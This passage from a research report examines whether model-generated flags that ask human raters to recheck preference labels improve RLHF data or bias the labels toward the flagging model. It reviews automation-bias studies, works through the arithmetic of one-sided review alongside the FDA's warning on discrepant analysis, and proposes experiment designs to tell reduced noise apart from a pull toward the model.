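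People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in copying digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors where they had to apply the rules in the instructions. In one table, the suggestion looked wrong but was right under the rules, and only 21% of people handled it correctly. These last two results are more worrying because preference labels often depend on interpreting a guideline. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them.

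The researchers also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer. They let more wrong suggestions through, which the paper's summary presents as a harm, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The effort each option takes matters for flags too. If raters have to write a justification for keeping a label but can change it with one click, some will change it to save time.

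Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% nor starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones improved accuracy. The second result is at odds with the drop in trust that Zouhar and colleagues observed, though they compared only the documents immediately before and after a visible mistake. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI and automation missed more errors. A developer could therefore get different labels from the same flags, depending on whom it hired.

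### Suggestions on subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task without clear right answers. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly discussions in New York about Covid vaccines. Raters could apply any number of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some raters worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as text or as labels already highlighted.

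Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The label for people who based their decisions on data went from 4 uses to 19. A researcher who wanted to know why people got vaccinated would have drawn a different conclusion from the labels chosen with suggestions than from those chosen without them.

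The suggestions also raised the model's measured performance. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels from people who had worked alone, its average F1 was 0.47, compared with 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. They repeated the test with Llama, another language model, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A reward model tested on labels it had influenced would also get an inflated score.

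Some of the new labels may have been improvements. With 20 labels to consider for every excerpt, a rater can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion could remind them of it. The scores above are consistent with both this explanation and copying. Comparing people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with people who saw Llama's could help distinguish the two. If the suggestions helped people notice things they would otherwise have missed, the two groups should have come to agree more with each other. If people were copying, each group should have moved mainly toward the model whose suggestions it saw.

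Asking raters for their impressions wouldn't have revealed a problem, because people who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and, in most groups, a better understanding of the task than people who worked alone. Both failed simple comprehension checks about as often. People who saw suggestions also took longer on the New York excerpts, averaging 66 to 91 seconds each compared with 54, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

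The shift of 40 points or more doesn't estimate how a flag would affect preference labels, because these raters were assigning theme labels and saw the suggestions before judging. The models are also old. A better model might make better suggestions, but people might be no less likely to follow its bad ones.

### Training raters to fit the preference model

Developers can also influence raters without suggesting a particular answer. Every method of learning from preferences assumes something about how people choose, and in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumption. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the full process this report examines, because the researchers changed how people judged, trained reward functions on the results and checked whether the reward functions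 were better.

Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had learned that the vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. Two reasonable people could still compare paths differently. If one path picks up a coin while heading away from the goal and another heads straight for the goal without reaching it, the first has collected more points so far, but the second shows better decisions. Most RLHF methods assume that people judge paths by points collected, using the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model. An alternative assumes that people judge each path by how far it falls short of the best possible play.

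In the first experiment, the researchers displayed one of these two quantities next to each path without telling participants to use it. Participants' choices still fitted the corresponding assumption significantly better than those of people who saw no numbers. The chosen apartment pairs had also influenced people's judgement without explicit advice. Reward functions trained on the participants' path choices led to near-optimal driving more often in nearly every comparison. This method needs the true scores, which nobody has for chat responses.

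In the second, more realistic experiment, the researchers taught people to judge by one of the two quantities and then had them compare paths without displaying any numbers. The training again made choices fit the intended assumption. Training people to judge by the quality of the decisions improved the reward functions, but training them to judge by points collected led to comparatively poor ones. Labels can therefore match a learning method's assumptions more closely without producing a better result. Each group had only ten people, so this finding is tentative, but it is a reason for caution.

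Training also didn't always carry over to a new task. The researchers trained people on the delivery grid, then tested them on a different game with different scoring. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions no longer judged them and reported more difficulty staying focused. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings.

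Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that none of this changes what people want, only how they express it. They can argue this because they taught participants the scoring rules and could check the results against them. Preference labels for chat responses have no such rules, so if training led raters to prefer longer answers, it would be unclear whether it had taught them to express an existing preference more clearly or given them a new one. The researchers also note that their competing assumptions mostly coincide when people compare single responses, so the specific methods may matter more for long conversations and multi-step tasks.

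### Has anyone tested this on preference labels?

A direct test would show raters their own conflicting preference labels, let them revise them, and train a reward model on the revised labels. A search found no such experiment.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* nearly had the necessary data. Its researchers could have shown the ten returning participants the 24 pairs on which their two answers differed, but that would have been far too few to train on.

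*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the closest large-scale study to this kind of review. It combined human checking with language models to select and correct preference data. Labels from a language model alone agreed least with a trusted set of human labels. Adding human checking raised the agreement, and giving the model relevant examples that people had already labelled raised it further. But the checking did not target raters who had contradicted themselves, and the trained raters still couldn't confidently choose the better response in many pairs.

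An experiment could combine parts of these studies at modest cost. Raters would judge the same pairs twice and be randomly assigned to three groups. Raters in the first group would see their own conflicting judgements with no model involved, those in the second would see only the conflicts a model had picked out, and those in the third would judge the same number of pairs again without being told why. Training a separate reward model on each group's final labels would show whether flagging helped more than a second look alone. The reward models would need to be tested on later judgements that raters made without flags, because labels revised under a model's influence would favour the reward model trained on them.

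## How can less noise be told apart from a pull toward the model?

Higher agreement between a rater and a model doesn't show that flagging has improved the labels. If raters judge again only the pairs on which they disagreed with the model, agreement rises even when they never see the model's choice and the model chooses at random. To tell reduced noise apart from a pull toward the model, researchers would need to include some random flags and some deliberately wrong ones, then see how the raters judge without flags.

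### Asking again only where the model disagrees

Suppose a rater and a model each judge 1,000 pairs in which one response is better. Each picks the better response 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 320 pairs, and the rater is right on half of those. The system asks the rater about these 320 again, hiding both the first answer and the model's, and the new answer replaces the old one. If the rater is again right 80% of the time, 256 of the 320 labels are right instead of 160. Accuracy across all 1,000 pairs rises from 80% to 89.6%, and agreement with the model rises from 68% to 84%.

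The labels have improved without anyone persuading the rater. But agreement would rise just as much if a coin flip replaced the model. In that case, the coin and the rater disagree on 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the rater judges those 500 again. The rater is right on 400 of them the first time and 400 the second, though not all the same ones. Accuracy on these pairs stays at 80%, but agreement across all 1,000 rises from 50% to 66%.

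| Model's accuracy | Pairs asked again | Rater's accuracy afterwards | Agreement before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 320 | 89.6% | 68%, 84% |
| 70% | 380 | 86.4% | 62%, 78% |
| 50% | 500 | 80% | 50%, 66% |
| 30% | 620 | 73.6% | 38%, 54% |

Agreement goes up by 16 points in every row. If the rater is right with probability p and the model with probability q, agreement rises by p(1 − p) and accuracy changes by p(1 − p)(2q − 1). The rise in agreement depends only on p, so it is not evidence that the model's choices were good.

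If the system asked raters about all 1,000 pairs again, about 160 labels would change toward the model by chance and about 160 would change away from it. When it asks only about pairs where the rater and the model disagree, labels can change only toward the model.

The accuracy formula is more encouraging for flagging. Flagging improves accuracy with any model that is right more than half the time, even one less accurate than the rater, provided the rater judges the flagged items afresh. A rater who adopted the model's answer in every disagreement would be exactly as accurate as the model, so a 70% accurate model would give 70% accuracy instead of 86.4%.

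No one reviews the errors that the rater and the model share. If their errors are independent, they share 40 in 1,000 pairs, but they will share more if both have the same habit, such as favouring long responses. Suppose each makes 200 errors and 120 of them are the same. The system then flags only 160 pairs for review, accuracy rises to 84.8%, and agreement rises from 84% to 92%. The final agreement is higher than in the first example, but the gain in accuracy is half as large.

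Researchers who use models to classify data face a similar problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses an analysis in which a model marked 26 of 1,000 job postings as remote work. The analysts reasoned that only those 26 needed inspection. Inspecting them would catch postings the model had wrongly marked as remote, but not remote jobs it had missed. In the LinkedIn data the paper examines, the misses may be many times more common.

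### Preferences with no right answer

Many preference labels record taste, so there may be no error to correct. Suppose a rater compares short and long answers of equal quality and prefers the short one 70% of the time. A model that favours short answers would flag only the 30% of labels that chose the long one. If the rater judges those again with the same preference, 70% of them switch to the short answer, which raises its share of all labels to 91%. A model that favours long answers would flag only the labels that chose the short one, and judging those again would lower its share to 49%.

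| Labels asked again | Final share for A | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| Only labels for B | 91% | 2.31 |
| Only labels for A | 49% | −0.04 |

The rater's taste is the same in all three rows, but a reward model trained on the labels would learn a strong preference for short answers, a mild one or almost none, depending on which answers the system questioned. The 30% of labels for B were evidence of how weak the preference was, and one-sided review removes most of that evidence. Accuracy can't serve as a check here. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write that in subjective tasks, which lack a clear notion of truth, researchers can measure whether an aid makes people more consistent but can't make meaningful claims about accuracy.

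### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an established but imperfect one. Some recheck only the patients on whom the two tests disagree, then recalculate the results. This is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

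In FDA's worked example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 people (95.9%). A definitive test of the other nine agrees with the new test in eight cases. If the researchers correct the established test's results to match the definitive test, apparent agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%). But the new test is right for only 212 people (96.4%), because both tests were wrong in seven cases that nobody rechecked. FDA notes that even a coin toss in place of the definitive test would raise apparent agreement. In this example, it would reach about 98% on average.

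The FDA recommends reporting the original results unchanged. To estimate accuracy, researchers must apply a definitive test to the disputed cases and to some of the cases on which the tests agreed. Repeating either original test on the disputed cases gives no useful information about performance, and this is the closest equivalent to asking the same rater again. Asking a rater again may still improve the labels, as in the first example, but the revised labels can't be used to measure the improvement.

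A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also reports that experts typically don't recommend the practice because it produces biased estimates. Some studies now avoid it. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes follow-up tests on the disputed samples but leaves the results of those tests out of the performance figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, by contrast, reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%" after the researchers retested disputed samples.

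The same design appears in studies of label errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used a committee of four language models to check 640 labels that recorded whether one text was factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers relabelled the items where the committee disagreed with the original label and left the rest unchanged. With the new labels, the language models' scores rose by up to 15%, and a smaller model trained on the original labels fell from second place to eighth out of nine.

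The published percentages imply that the committee disagreed with about 182 of the labels, and that the researchers sided with the committee on about 84 of those. That raised the committee's agreement with the dataset from 72% to 85%. Deciding each of the 182 by coin toss would have raised it to about 86%, so the higher agreement alone doesn't show that the labels improved.

Other results in the study are better evidence. The researchers agreed with the committee more often when it was more confident, which would not happen if they were choosing at random. When the committee's confidence exceeded 95%, they found the original label wrong in over two-thirds of cases. Reversing the labels that the committee confidently rejected also improved a model trained on them, whereas reversing random labels did not. But Nahum and colleagues measured that improvement on the new test labels, which could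 differ from the originals only by changing to the committee's answer.

### Training the flagging model on the revised labels

One-sided review becomes harder to detect when the developer trains the next flagging model on labels that the previous one helped revise. In the example of short and long answers, flagging the B labels cuts disagreement with the model from 30% to 9%. It would look as if the raters had improved. A new model trained on those labels would also favour A more strongly.

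If the system then flags the remaining B labels again, A's share rises to 97.3%, then to 99.2% after another round. The gap grows from 0.85 to 4.8 points even though the rater's taste hasn't changed. A model that favours B would reduce A's share from 70% to 49%, 34% and 24% over three rounds. After the second, the labels would show a clear preference for B, which the rater usually rejects.

Collecting new labels in each round stops this escalation, because the rater's first answers still favour A 70% of the time. But the original distortion remains if the model keeps flagging answers for the same side. The final labels will then favour A 91% or 49% of the time, depending on which side it flags.

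Flagging only when the model is confident helps in some cases. A model trained on a 49–51 split would not strongly favour either response, so flagging would stop and new labels would return to 70%. But a cut-off can exaggerate small differences. Suppose the system flags a label when the model gives the other response at least a 65% chance. A 64% preference stays the same, while a 66% preference becomes 88% after one round. The next model may then apply the stronger preference to similar pairs, pushing those at 64% over the cut-off too.

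Shared errors can also become permanent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which many labels are wrong in the same way because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. Common methods for finding label errors train a model on the labels and flag those that differ from its predictions. Here, the model learns the mistaken convention and predicts the wrong labels with high confidence, so these methods miss them. The paper concludes that people have to review the documents to establish the error rate.

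Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a pull toward the model either, because one model can influence them all. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that all five raters chose was 8% when they worked alone and up to 38% when they saw its suggestions. The researchers point out that agreement rises when everyone sees the same suggestions, so the rise is a sign of quality only if the model's labels are more correct than the raters' own.

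### An experiment that could separate the two

Extending the three-group experiment from the previous section would allow researchers to measure a pull directly. After judging the pairs twice, each group would receive one of four kinds of flag:

- random flags, on labels that a computer picks by chance
- deliberately wrong flags, which favour a response that trusted reference labels show to be worse
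- flags that show only the rater's own two conflicting answers
- flags that show the same kind of conflict along with the model's choice

Random flags show the effect of a second look alone. In the simulations by Al Forhad and Shi, even asking again about random items improved the trained model, so a comparison with no review would overstate how much the flags help. The difference between the last two groups shows the effect of revealing the model's choice.

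Deliberately wrong flags measure how often people give in. A rater who is right 80% of the time and judges afresh will abandon a correct label 20% of the time. If the rater also accepts whatever the flag favours in 30% of cases, that figure rises to 44% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). With s as the share of correct labels that raters abandon, the rate of giving in is

(s after wrong flags − s after random flags) / (1 − s after random flags).

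That gives (0.44 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 30%. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses a similar correction because people who check a system's proposed names for objects in images tend to accept them too readily. Detecting a 30% rate would take about 55 wrong flags and 55 random ones, while detecting a 10% rate would take about 440 of each. Both would take more flags if raters differed a lot from one another. The researchers would also have to keep the labels that raters were misled into giving out of any real training data, and tell the raters afterwards that they had been misled.

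Overall accuracy could hide a pull toward the model. If a rater and a model are each right 80% of the time and the rater adopts the model's choice on 30% of all pairs, the rater's overall accuracy stays at 80%, but it rises to 86% on pairs where the model is right and falls to 56% on pairs where the model is wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, the rater's overall accuracy would rise to 83%, but accuracy on the pairs the model gets wrong would still be 56%. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for pairs the model gets right and pairs it gets wrong.

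When the raters judge the pairs again a few weeks later, without flags, comparing these judgements with the original labels is misleading. On the 320 disputed pairs in the first example, the original answers would match a later independent answer 50% of the time, while fresh second answers would match 68% of the time. The revised labels would look more stable than the originals even if the flags had merely prompted another try. If the raters had copied the model once and then gone back to judging for themselves, the revised labels would match the later judgements 50% of the time. If they had permanently adopted the model's choices, including its errors, the match would be 100%. A high match rate can therefore mean either steadier judgement or a lasting pull toward the model.

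On matters of taste, where no reference labels exist, the researchers could randomly choose which response a flag favours. If raters who saw a flag for A still choose A more often weeks later than raters who saw a flag for B on the same pair, the flag must have influenced them. Real reflection might also change people's minds, but the direction of that change shouldn't depend on which response was randomly chosen.

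Each group's reward model should learn from all of that group's labels. Comparing only the flagged pairs would be unfair, because the groups received flags on different pairs. The table shows which results would support each explanation.

| Measurement | Less noise | Pull toward the model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to wrong flags | Raters abandon correct labels no more often than after random flags | Raters abandon them more often |
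| Accuracy where the model is wrong | Rises or stays the same | Falls |
| Later judgements on matters of taste | The same whichever response the flag favoured | Lean toward the response the flag favoured |
| Reward model, tested on people who never saw flags | Predicts their choices better than the model from the random-flag group | Predicts them no better, but agrees more with the flagging model |

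Both effects could occur at once. Raters might correct real mistakes on clear pairs but defer to the model on close ones, so the researchers should also break down the results by how strongly raters initially preferred one response.

Other language models would make poor substitutes for people in these tests. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's labels matched those of people who had worked alone. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) includes several parts of the design, but its results are weaker because a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided which labels were wrong. The paper flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, compared them with random pairs, and trained language models on different cleaned versions of the training data. Gemini judged flagged pairs to be mislabelled about 1.7 times as often as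 random ones. It confirmed 191 errors, but the count fell to 118 when a majority of the judging models had to agree. Cleaned labels that match these models better could be more accurate, or just closer to what the models favour.

### What the safeguards cost

Keeping both answers is the easiest safeguard, because it requires no extra judgements, but how the developer counts them matters a great deal. Suppose the rater in the 70–30 example has given 100 labels and the system asks again about the 30 for B.

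| How the developer counts the two answers | Share for A | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer replaces the old one | 91% | 2.31 |
| Each answer gets half a vote | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| Each answer counts as a full label | 70% | 0.85 |

Counting every answer in full removes the distortion. The rater favours A 70% of the time on each occasion, so 91 of the 130 labels are for A. This also preserves much of the benefit when there is a right answer. In the example with 1,000 pairs, 160 of the reviewed pairs would get one vote for each response. Those votes would roughly cancel out, and 91.4% of the other 840 pairs would have the right label.

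A disadvantage of keeping both answers is that disputed pairs count twice, so the reward model learns more from the cases where raters and the flagging model disagree. The training system also has to accept contradictory labels. If the second answers reflect a pull toward the model, keeping the first answers as well reduces the pull but doesn't remove it.

Flagging agreements as well as disagreements lets labels move either toward or away from the model, and it would leave the 70–30 preference intact. However, reviewing everything would take 1,000 new judgements instead of 320. If the new answers replaced the old ones, accuracy would return to 80%, because the rater would introduce as many errors as they fixed. It makes more sense to review a random sample of agreements, compare them with outside reference labels where possible, and use the result only to estimate how many shared errors remain.

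Such a sample can be small if a rough estimate is enough. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) audited a software-security benchmark. Experts settled 107 disagreements, and reviewers then checked 90 of the 1,400 other tasks without seeing the earlier labels. They found two errors, which implies about 12 wrong labels after adjusting for how they chose the sample. They found no errors among 40 tasks with no reported problem, but that would be unsurprising even if as many as 7% of such tasks were mislabeled. Precise estimates require many more checks. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of image labels, estimating an error rate of about 8% to within two percentage points typically took 1,400 to 1,540 checks, with methods that let the researchers stop once the estimate was precise enough.

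Hiding the earlier label and the model's verdict makes it harder for raters to defer to either. Nahum and colleagues hid both and also shuffled the items. Hiding them doesn't correct the one-sided choice of items, since the arithmetic above already assumes that the rater sees neither answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find doubtful labels for people to redo, hid the model's predictions from the main raters, and later tested Claude on the same benchmark. The researchers warn that this selection may have affected Claude's scores.

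Raters may be able to infer the model's verdict even when it is hidden. A rater who remembers choosing A, and knows that the system asks again only about disagreements, can work out that the model chose B. Also repeating some comparisons on which the rater and the model agreed prevents this.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give a mathematical reason to ask for a fresh label instead of asking whether the old one is right. In their example, someone has preferred the longer of two responses, and the judges who later review that label may share a bias toward length. Suppose a biased judge approves a wrong label exactly as often as an unbiased judge approves a right one. If the label starts with an 80% chance of being right and there is a 30% chance that the judges share the bias, then under their formula the chance that the label is right never rises above about 90%, however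 many judges approve it. Treating the approvals as independent would push that chance close to 100%. A fresh label can resolve the doubt only if the bias affects fresh labels differently from approvals. The argument depends on an assumed pattern of bias, and most of their tests use simulated data.

A fresh judgement takes more time than a quick confirmation, and the rater can't learn from seeing the contradiction. A developer who wants raters to benefit from the model's view could let them ask for it after they have answered. Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues (2023), in *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging*, propose this option along with two others, showing advice before the person decides and showing it automatically afterwards. They expect advice shown first to influence people most, but they didn't test this.

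Allowing "no preference" reduces the distortion only if the developer keeps those answers. Suppose the rater in the 70–30 example chooses it 40% of the time, leaving 42% for A and 18% for B. Asking the rater again about only the B labels changes the split to about 50% for A, 3% for B and 47% for "no preference". If each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each response, A's share rises from 62% to 73%, a smaller shift than from 70% to 91% without the option. If the developer discards these answers, A's share of the remaining labels rises from 70% to 94%, a larger shift than without the option.

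The FDA similarly warns against discarding inconclusive test results, and suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Giving raters an inconclusive option makes preference labels less detailed. Some raters will choose it to save effort, and counting it as half a vote for each response shrinks the gap in this example from 0.85 to 0.49 points before the system has flagged anything.
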